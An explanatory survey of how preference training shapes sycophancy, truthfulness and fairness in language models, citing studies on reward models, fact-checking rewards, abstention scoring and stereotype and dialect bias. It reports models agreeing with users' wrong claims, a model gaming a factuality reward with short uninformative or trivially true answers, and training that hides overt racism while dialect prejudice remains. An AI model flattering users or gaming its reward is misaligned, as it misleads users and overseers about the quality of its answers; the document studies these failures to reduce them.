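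Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. Corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the user scored higher on roughly 30–40%. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on that 30–40% and reduced it on the rest.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the problem arises earlier. The study used three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, echoed the user's opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice.

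After supervised training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four others and left one unchanged. The largest later increase came from training OLMo 3 with automatically checked rewards, which raised its score for echoing opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

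These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, because a model can already be sycophantic when preference training starts, and the training can then amplify sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others, with little change overall. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and pointed out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out. The supervised stage may also reflect human preferences indirectly. OpenAI's supervised examples include responses generated by existing models, which may already have learned to please raters.

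Groups of raters differ in how much they favor answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, distinguishes agreement that the user's claim deserves from agreement that it does not. The researchers measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. For moral claims that the researchers' automatic grader classified as invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

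One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do when they press thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this increases the reward for sycophancy, because people who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that repeat it. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so the comparison does not test the conjecture.

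*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a comparison reduces many considerations to one choice and leaves agreement with the user as an easy proxy for quality. Comparisons do lose information in this way. But Community Alignment also consists of comparisons and shows almost no overall tilt towards agreement, so the format alone cannot explain sycophancy.

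Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Even an earlier conversation with a different person raised it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

### Better guidelines, more time and expert raters

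Much of this evidence comes from hurried people judging subjects they do not know well, so better working conditions should help. Wen and colleagues' answer key for the reading questions supports this, since it came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

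Hosking and colleagues also caught errors that crowdworkers had missed. They suggest that precise instructions, several examples and trained, knowledgeable raters could reduce the bias. Their own annotations are weak evidence that expertise itself helps, because they had designed the study and knew what to look for.

In the illustration, a modest increase in q from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the share of comparisons that the false answer wins from 56% to 42%, which is enough to reverse the direction of training. Adding more raters of the same quality is less dependable. If five independent raters decide by majority vote, a false answer that would win 42% of single comparisons wins 35% of the time, but one that would win 56% wins 61% of the time.

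Skilled raters and raters with more time also miss errors. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run the code and still approved nearly half of the wrong programs after the model was trained. The reward model that had learned from untimed judgments also produced a model that fooled evaluators who had three minutes per answer. None of these experiments trained otherwise identical models on crowdworkers' and experts' labels, so the size of the benefit from using experts is unknown. Even with good raters, training rewards the errors they miss, which is a reason to [check facts directly](#) where possible.

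Replacing the raters with a model does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score answers using rubrics built around values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had chosen as likely to favour sycophancy. A small Llama model trained on rubrics that emphasised these values gave inappropriate agreement about three percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that suppressed them. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

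## Truthfulness: rewards checked against evidence

Showing raters the evidence can help them catch false claims. In the earlier illustration, this raises q, the chance that a rater spots an error, even if the rater knows nothing about the subject.

### Raters with sources in front of them

OpenAI tried this shortly before InstructGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, copy out passages and write a paragraph-length answer that cited them. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each shown with its passages. Without the passages, they would have had to research every claim themselves, which Nakano and colleagues considered difficult and subjective. The team trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest.

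Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative, since a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. Every version of WebGPT scored higher than every version of GPT-3 on this benchmark. GPT-3 had no access to the web, so the comparison does not show how much the raters' feedback contributed.

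Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made checking easier still. Their system, DeepMind's GopherCite, backed each answer with a quote from a web page, and the software allowed only word-for-word quotes. Raters saw the answer and the quote separately. They marked whether the answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether it was supported (the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true), then chose the answer they preferred.

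GopherCite's answers met both standards on 80% of factual questions and 67% of requests for an explanation. The system could also decline to answer when the reward model gave its best attempt a low score. When it skipped about a third of the questions, the shares rose to 90% and 80% of those it answered. But it also withheld many good answers, since about 60% of the skipped factual questions must have had one for the share to rise only from 80% to 90%.

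DeepMind applied the same idea to a chatbot, Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow wrote a search query, read the results from Google and then replied. The interface could show the results beside the reply as evidence.

A supported claim can still be false. The source may be wrong or out of date, like the museum leaflet with the old closing time. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, without filtering out untrustworthy ones. A quote can also be accurate but misleading out of context, and Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite sometimes picked misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. They told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, but when raters don't know, a false claim with a convincing quote earns the same reward as a true one.

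### Replacing the rater with a fact-checker

A person still has to read the quotes for each answer. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) ranked answers automatically instead.

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes. In a typical procedure, a language model first splits this into three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. A search system then finds relevant passages, for example in Wikipedia, and a checking model decides whether they support each claim. Curie was born in Warsaw, so the answer scores 2/3. A second answer that also gets her birthplace right scores 3/3. The developer can make the second answer the preferred answer in a DPO pair, or use the scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

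Tian and colleagues trained Llama 2 with DPO, using one set of rankings based on retrieved evidence and another that needed no retrieval. On topics this training did not cover, the resulting models made a larger share of correct claims than models trained with ordinary RLHF.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) investigated why ordinary alignment training encourages false claims and found a cause in each stage.

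In the supervised stage, the model copies good answers that may contain facts it never learned, which seems to teach it to state things it does not know. Lin and colleagues tested this on biographies written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model got 55% of its claims right with retrieved documents and 39% without them. But training it on the more accurate biographies left it slightly less accurate than training it on its own unaided ones (36% versus 38%). The difference was much larger with DPO. Accuracy fell to 24% when the winners were biographies written with documents and the losers were unaided ones. It was 42% when both were unaided and the fact-checking score picked the winner.

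In the preference stage, the reward favours long, detailed answers, and the extra detail brings extra errors. Training a 70-billion-parameter model to better follow instructions raised its correct claims per biography from 21 to 25, but also raised its false claims from 27 to 35. The model supplied the preferences by judging its own answers, so this experiment is not direct evidence about human raters. However, Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, did worse, with 23 correct claims and 44 false ones per biography.

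As a remedy, Lin and colleagues first sort prompts by whether they need a factual answer. For those that do, supervised training uses answers the model wrote from its own knowledge, and DPO includes additional pairs of answers ranked by the fact-checker. In biographies, 48% of the resulting model's claims were correct, compared with 42% after ordinary training, and an automatic judge rated the two models' general answers about equally. When DPO used only the factuality pairs, 47% of claims were correct, but the judge preferred that model's general answers to the ordinary model's only 41% of the time.

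The original text predictor did better than any of these when shown five example biographies, with 53% of its claims correct. FLAME therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost in ordinary training.

Other methods change what the model learns from each comparison. Even when an answer is preferred for its factuality, it may contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO can make those more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) scores each sentence for factuality, and the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses yes-or-no factuality labels to correct pairs in existing preference data where the preferred answer is less factual.

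### One point for an answer without errors

A score based on the share of correct claims can rise even if the answer keeps all its errors. An answer with seven correct claims and three false ones scores 0.7. Adding ten true but pointless claims raises the score to 0.85.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead used an all-or-nothing reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They took real user prompts that called for facts and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt. For each answer, a search program picked the most relevant passages from the saved pages, and a checking model compared the whole answer with them. The answer got 1 point if the checker found no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so the answer with three errors and its padded version would both get 0. The training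 algorithm, GRPO, then made answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely.

The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The last column is from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to general prompts with those of a reference model.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
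|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on fact-checked pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Chen and colleagues report the drop in the first column, from 61.9% to 37.5%, as 39.3% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). In biographies, the model went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were wrong.

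The row for overall quality is closest to ordinary preference training. Training with that reward made long answers slightly less accurate. The judge that scored overall quality gave more weight to detail than to accuracy. When Chen and colleagues corrected the factual error in one example, its score rose by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Rewarding the share of supported claims made answers more accurate, but it also pushed the model towards general statements that were trivially true and lowered its AlpacaEval win rate by 12.5 points. The all-or-nothing reward can also be gamed, because a very short answer contains little that could contradict a source. With a weak KL penalty, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, but tripling the penalty prevented this.

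Later results are less encouraging. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, reran both rewards as baselines on five sets of prompts. Their score combines the share of supported claims with whether the answer contains enough of them. The all-or-nothing reward barely changed the average score on Qwen3-8B (65.6 to 65.8) and lowered it slightly on Qwen3-4B (60.6 to 59.7), but raised it on Llama-3.1-8B (61.5 to 68.1). The reward for the share of supported claims did about equally well.

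The choice of score probably does not explain the missing gain on Qwen3-8B, because a model that drops half of its claims and keeps nearly all the correct ones should also do better on Luo and colleagues' score. Chen and colleagues may have tuned their own method more carefully than a competitor would, or the result may depend on training details that differed between the two projects. Until someone reconciles the two results, the 39.3% is best read as what the method can achieve in a favourable setup.

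In Luo and colleagues' own method, models learn to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. With further training on guidance from a larger model, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6. Training the same model to decline questions it might get wrong lowered its score to 30.2, because a refusal contains no supported claims.

### When "I don't know" is the better answer

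Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, answering pays if the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 3 it has to be more than 75% likely. With c = 0 the threshold is zero, so guessing always pays. The model does not have to calculate any of this. If its answers to some kind of question are right 40% of the time and c is 1, they earn −0.2 points on average, and training gradually favours "I don't know".

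*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the field has been using c = 0. It compares models to students who guess on a hard exam because a blank answer earns nothing. In its account, some false statements arise in the original training on text, whenever nothing in the data lets the model distinguish a fact from a plausible error. These errors persist because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and developers optimise models to do well on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, since adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else.

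Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, applied the c = 1 rule in training. A checking model compared each answer with a reference answer, and the policy got +1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B was tested with retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions. With training, its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. An RLHF baseline gave wrong answers 39.7% of the time.

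They also trained a version that got −1 for "I don't know" as well as for wrong answers. It was right more often (60.3%), but it almost never abstained and was wrong 39.5% of the time. This follows because GRPO learns from score differences within a group of answers. If a group contains only wrong answers and an "I don't know", they all get the same score, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining.

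Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns *a* points, the threshold becomes (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). The table adds this threshold and the share of right answers calculated from their figures.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
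| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as expected from the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best because it gives the largest difference between the numbers of right and wrong answers. But this measure assumes that a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. If each wrong answer lost three points, the model with the +0.5 reward would score higher, averaging about 0.03 points per question compared with −0.02 for the neutral one.

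Chen and colleagues' reward gave 1 point both for a right answer and for "I don't know", and 0 for a wrong answer. The same formula puts the threshold for this reward at 100%, so a model that only maximised it would never risk an answer. The KL penalty keeps the trained model answering by holding it close to a model that rarely abstained. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model abstained 55% of the time. It got 40% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 22% before training.

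### What the checker can miss

All of this assumes that the checker recognises every wrong answer. If it catches only a share q of them and marks the rest as right, a wrong answer receives an average reward of (1 − q) − qc. With a penalty of c = 1 and a checker that catches 90% of errors, the expected reward for answering is positive above a confidence of 44%, instead of 50% with a perfect checker. The threshold drops to 17% if the checker catches 60% of errors. If it catches only 50%, guessing has a positive expected reward at any confidence above zero, despite the penalty.

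A checker can miss errors when its evidence is incomplete. Chen and colleagues' checker looks only for contradictions, so it doesn't penalize false claims about things the saved pages never mention. They also left out prompts for which they found fewer than three documents. This makes sense if the checker needs evidence, but it removes many of the obscure subjects on which models are most likely to make things up.

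The checker may also share the model's gaps in knowledge. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Math and Code* that both are language models trained on similar text, so a judge that relies on its own knowledge can miss errors caused by those gaps. Wei and colleagues got nearly the same results with three different judges. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of judge, but it is weaker evidence against gaps that all three share.

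Fan and colleagues avoid the judge by counting how often the subject and object of a sentence appear near each other in Wikipedia. Among 700 sentences they checked by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. Adding this signal to a reward for correct final answers improved the accuracy of all six models they tested, and training was at least five times faster than with other factuality rewards. But the count is a crude test of truth because it ignores how the subject and object are related. The false sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris" would probably score well, since she spent most of her career there. The method also penalises refusals as heavily as wrong answers, so it doesn't train the model to decline questions it would get wrong.

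A model can read the evidence perfectly and still be wrong if the evidence is misleading. Tamo and colleagues, who studied diagnoses from patient records, also trained models with a reward that weighted agreement with the evidence twice as heavily as a correct diagnosis. For a small Llama model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The score used to decide whether a diagnosis was supported was also part of the training reward, so some of this gain may reflect better performance on that score. But a separate judge also found the diagnoses more accurate. The method takes the strongest signal from any part of the record, so one section that strongly suggests the wrong disease can outweigh several that count mildly against it.

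### What people still have to decide

Automatic checking works best where people agree on the facts. Lin and colleagues chose biographies for their first experiments partly because most facts about a public figure are "non-debatable". Nakano and colleagues let WebGPT end its search and skip a question as "controversial". Someone has to decide which questions are controversial, and many are hard to classify. Whether a minimum wage rise reduced employment in a particular city is an empirical question, but competent economists may read the same data differently, and a checker that retrieves only one side's papers would mark the other side's answer as false.

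Choosing the sources is therefore a human judgement, even if a search engine makes most of the individual choices. Deciding what belongs in an answer is also a human judgement. A fact-checker can confirm that ten statements about coffee are true, but not that they answer the user's question, so Lin and colleagues kept a separate reward for following instructions.

People also have to set c. In a pub quiz, a wrong guess does little harm, so c could be close to zero. For a drug dose, a developer might want the model to be at least 90% sure, which requires c = 9. Using c = 1 for both would train the model to give a dose even when it is only 51% sure.

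## Fairness: what is asked for and what reward models learn

Developers have no reference for checking fairness like the encyclopaedia a fact-checker can use to check Marie Curie's birthplace. They also use the word "fairness" for several different demands, and a model can meet one while failing another.

### Four demands under one name

The most familiar demand is that a model should not stereotype people. If it writes a hundred stories about a nurse and an engineer, it should not make the nurse a woman and the engineer a man every time. It should also not assume that someone is violent or good at maths because of their religion or ethnicity.

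Equal treatment means that a model should give the same answer when only a group marker changes. A group marker is any detail that signals membership of a group, such as a name or a pronoun. If two users paste in CVs that are identical except that one is signed Ahmed and the other Andrew, the model should recommend the same jobs to both.

Equal quality of service means that the model works equally well for different people. A user who writes in dialect should get answers as accurate and safe as those given to a user who writes in the standard language.

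Political even-handedness is a similar idea applied to viewpoints. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes three detailed paragraphs defending one position but offers only bullet points for the opposing one.

Economists also use "fairness" for the division of goods, which is a separate problem. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had four models from 2024 divide items among people who valued them differently. Humans often choose the division that leaves everyone about equally satisfied. The models rarely proposed it, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked it from a list of options.

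### Where the demands diverge

A model that gives the same career advice to Ahmed and Andrew passes a test that swaps names, but it can still serve dialect speakers worse if it often misreads their questions. A model could also write balanced stories about nurses and engineers while recommending better-paid jobs to Andrew than to Ahmed.

A model is sometimes right to treat groups differently. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for most women but low for a man, so a model that reassured everyone with that result would mislead men. Whether someone's ancestor could vote in New York in 1910 depends on the ancestor's sex. In these cases, the model should apply the same standard to everyone, even though that standard gives different answers for men and women.

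A model can avoid stereotypes and still report accurate statistics. Most nurses are women, and a model can say so when a user asks. It makes a mistake when it infers that a particular nurse must be a woman.

Political even-handedness requires similar effort and quality in the answers given for each side. The answers needn't be identical, since the case for a tax cut and the case against it have different contents. This standard suits some disagreements better than others, because one side may have its facts wrong.

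### Getting fairness into feedback

Labelling guidelines are the most direct way to ask for fairness. When OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT, it asked raters whether an output denigrated a protected class, which a rater can usually tell by reading it.

Unequal treatment is much harder to see. A model's suggestion that Ahmed apply for work as a security guard may be sensible advice. A rater could spot the difference in treatment only by learning that the model gave Andrew, who has the same CV, a list of management jobs. But in an ordinary comparison both answers respond to the same prompt, so no label directly compares how the model treats two users.

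Developers can instead build comparison pairs that differ only in a group marker, such as "the engineer said she was late" and "the engineer said he was late". The right verdict here is normally a tie, and Bradley-Terry training needs a winner. One way around this is to include each pair twice, with each version winning once. If Δ is the score gap between the two versions, the average loss is

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

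which is smallest when Δ is 0.

Training can amplify even slight preferences. If raters choose the "he" version 52% of the time, a policy that starts out writing both versions equally often would in theory end up writing "he" 69% of the time when β is 0.1.

When one version in a pair is a stereotype, developers can label the other as preferred. They can also write down the standard and have a model apply it. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for responses that better match a written list of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

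A developer can also penalise score gaps between groups directly. A simple version adds a second term to the reward model's loss:

−(1/N) Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + λ · (1/M) Σ (r(A) − r(B))²

The first sum runs over N ordinary preference labels, and the second over M matched pairs, where A and B answer the same prompt and differ only in the group marker. The number λ sets how much accuracy on the ordinary labels the developer will give up for smaller gaps.

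Squaring each gap before averaging keeps positive and negative gaps from canceling out. Suppose a reward model scores "she" 2 points above "he" in sentences about nurses and 2 points below in sentences about engineers. This model has learned the stereotype, but its average gap is zero, so a penalty on the average would also be zero. The formula above gives a penalty of 4λ.

If the marker is in the prompt, as with the two CVs, the penalty should compare the difference between two answers' scores under each prompt, because raw scores can't be compared across prompts. If management jobs score 1.5 points above security work for Andrew but 0.5 points above it for Ahmed, the gap to penalise is 1 point.

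Such a penalty applies to justified and unjustified differences alike, so somebody still has to choose the matched pairs. If a developer included the haemoglobin question among them, the penalty would push the reward model towards favouring the same reassurance for men and women.

### What 27 reward models prefer

Developers often use a public reward model instead of training their own, and they usually choose it by its benchmark rank. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) investigates whether a high rank also means less social bias. It tests 27 models and analyses five strong ones in depth. The 27 include dedicated reward models and policies trained with DPO, whose scores can be calculated from their probabilities.

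Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for stereotypes with StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with several possible continuations. For example, a context might be "My neighbour is a librarian." The stereotyped continuation could be "She hardly ever speaks", and the anti-stereotyped one "She sings in a punk band". They calculated the share p of items for which each model scored the anti-stereotyped continuation higher, then converted it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Zero means no overall preference, and a negative number means the model scored the stereotyped continuation higher more often.

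Four of the five models had overall scores between −0.04 and −0.21, which looks close to neutral. The table breaks down the result for Skywork-8B, the model with the score closest to zero. The last column converts the log-odds back into percentages.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Stereotype scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 58% |
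| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 51% |

Skywork-8B favours stereotypes about gender and profession and avoids those about race and religion. It is far from neutral on all four, but these opposite preferences nearly cancel out in the average.

The other models show a similar pattern. All five favoured gender stereotypes, and four favoured occupational ones. Four leaned clearly against racial stereotypes. All five also leaned against religious stereotypes, but with only 78 pairs, the result was statistically significant for just one model. Among the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider group, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none significantly preferred the anti-stereotype. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype.

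Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not gender and occupational ones. This is plausible, since developers and raters probably watch for racism more closely than for gender stereotypes such as a female secretary in a story. But the study did not compare the models with versions from before preference training. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so its stereotypes may predate that training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models seem to retain stereotypes similar to those of language models, although every model it studied had different preferences.

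A benchmark rank is of limited help in choosing a less biased model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez correlated their own measures with scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for the 24 models with published results. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
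| Accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

The negative figure for gender is not quite statistically significant, and it reflects the mix of models, since the DPO-trained policies cluster near zero whatever their rank. Among dedicated reward models, rank barely predicts gender stereotyping, so the figure does not mean that better reward models are more sexist.

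The figures for race and religion also need care, because they come mostly from differences between model families, each built on a single base model. Within a family, higher-ranked models did not tend to show less racial or religious stereotyping. So a developer who picks the higher-ranked of two reward models built on Llama 3 should not expect it to be less biased.

### Stereotypes versus irrelevant text

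A reward model that gave a low score to any sentence touching on a sensitive subject would look unbiased but be useless for judging answers. StereoSet can be used to check for this because each item also includes an irrelevant continuation, such as "The lake froze in January" after "My neighbour is a librarian".

Four of the five models scored the stereotyped sentence above the irrelevant one in 87–95% of pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez point out that a reward model which attends to context should do this, because the stereotyped sentence at least follows from what came before. The result shows that these four models did not get their near-neutral averages by ignoring the context.

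InternLM2-7B, the model that avoided stereotypes most strongly, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. This preference was largest on race and religion, where its avoidance of stereotypes was also strongest. Across the 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more tended to have a weaker preference for coherent text (correlation 0.63). If a developer used such a model to pick the best of several answers, it might pick one that changes the subject, though Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test this.

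The results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When explicitly instructed to judge a continuation, InternLM2-7B scored the coherent stereotype above the irrelevant sentence in about 87% of pairs, like the other models, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypes became a slight preference for stereotypes. The trade-off between avoiding bias and respecting context may therefore be partly a product of the test format, at least for this model.

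### "He" and "she" in the same sentence

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested equal treatment with WinoGender, which puts male, female and neutral pronouns into otherwise identical sentences about people at work. The five models did not all favor the same gender. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in about 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in about 65%. Eurus-RM-7B also scored "they" above both of the others in more than 80% of comparisons.

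ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between "he" and "she", but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models, choosing them about 67% of the time. Both tests are meant to measure gender bias, but the first measures whether changing the pronoun changes the score and the second whether the model prefers stereotyped descriptions, so a model can pass either one and fail the other. A developer who ran only the pronoun test would call ArmoRM-8B unbiased.

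WinoGender results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the text changed between 9% and 32% of the models' individual decisions and reduced Skywork-8B's preference for the male version from 73% to 61%. A developer would do better to run several tests with several phrasings, ideally close to the model's intended use, than to rely on a single bias score.

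### Dialect prejudice

Unlike explicit markers such as names and pronouns, dialect signals a person's background without anyone mentioning it. The evidence against relying on human feedback is strongest for dialect.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted an experiment from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a version of each in standard American English. For example, "be feelin too real", said of bad dreams, became "feel too real". They put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". They also tested unrelated tweets in the two dialects and found similar results.

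The study covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the prompt mentioned African Americans, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt used the dialect without mentioning them, the top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. Models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Courts don't decide cases this way, but an employer's screening software might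 well process an applicant's own writing.

Hofmann and colleagues measured the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The table gives the average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, of the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
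|---|---|---|
| An explicit mention of African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Open prejudice gave way to praise, while the small change in covert prejudice (second row) was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training teaches models to hide racism on the surface. They sometimes also write that models with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, which their direct comparison does not support, although the difference between the two rows did grow. GPT-3.5 also differs from GPT-3 in more than its feedback training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training.

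The result fits what preference labels can record. Raters can reject an insulting sentence about African Americans, but they can't see that the same model would have suggested a better job if the user had written "they feel too real". Hofmann and colleagues add that developers know about overt racism, so they filter it out and test for it, but few had thought to do either for dialect.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated the prompts and answers from 1,843 RewardBench comparisons into African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. They then tested whether 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher. All 17 were less accurate on the translated text, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

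Some of the errors are more serious than the average would lead a reader to expect. One reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave away the number when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but did the reverse when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another model scored a kind, practical reply higher than a refusal to help, but it scored the refusal higher when the replies were in African American English.

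The reward models also scored the mainstream version of an answer above its African American English translation, even when the prompt was in African American English. In training, this would push a policy towards replying in mainstream English. The size of the effect is uncertain because some of the lower scores may reflect awkward text. Speakers had rated sentences from one of the translation tools at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On pairs written or translated by people, mostly tweets, six of the 17 models scored the mainstream version higher and nine scored the African American English version higher, often by small margins. But these pairs had no prompts, so they are an odd test for a reward model.

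It is also unclear whether replying in mainstream English is a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suitable for its role than one that used standard English. They argue that the people affected should decide. The drop in accuracy is a fault either way, since nobody wants a worse answer because of their dialect.

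One likely cause is that models are trained on little text in the dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Mire and colleagues also found it underrepresented in preference data. People who label text for toxicity are more likely to mark tweets in the dialect as offensive, so more labels from the same raters could make the problem worse.

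### Political even-handedness

In 2025, two developers published their own tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles. On immigration, the wording ranged from "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

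GPT-4o scored up to 0.107 and the reasoning model o3 up to 0.138 on a political bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias and emotionally charged ones a moderate amount, with charged liberal questions producing more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias, but most real conversations have nothing to do with politics.

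Anthropic published its test a month later. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as two requests for persuasive essays about health policy, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
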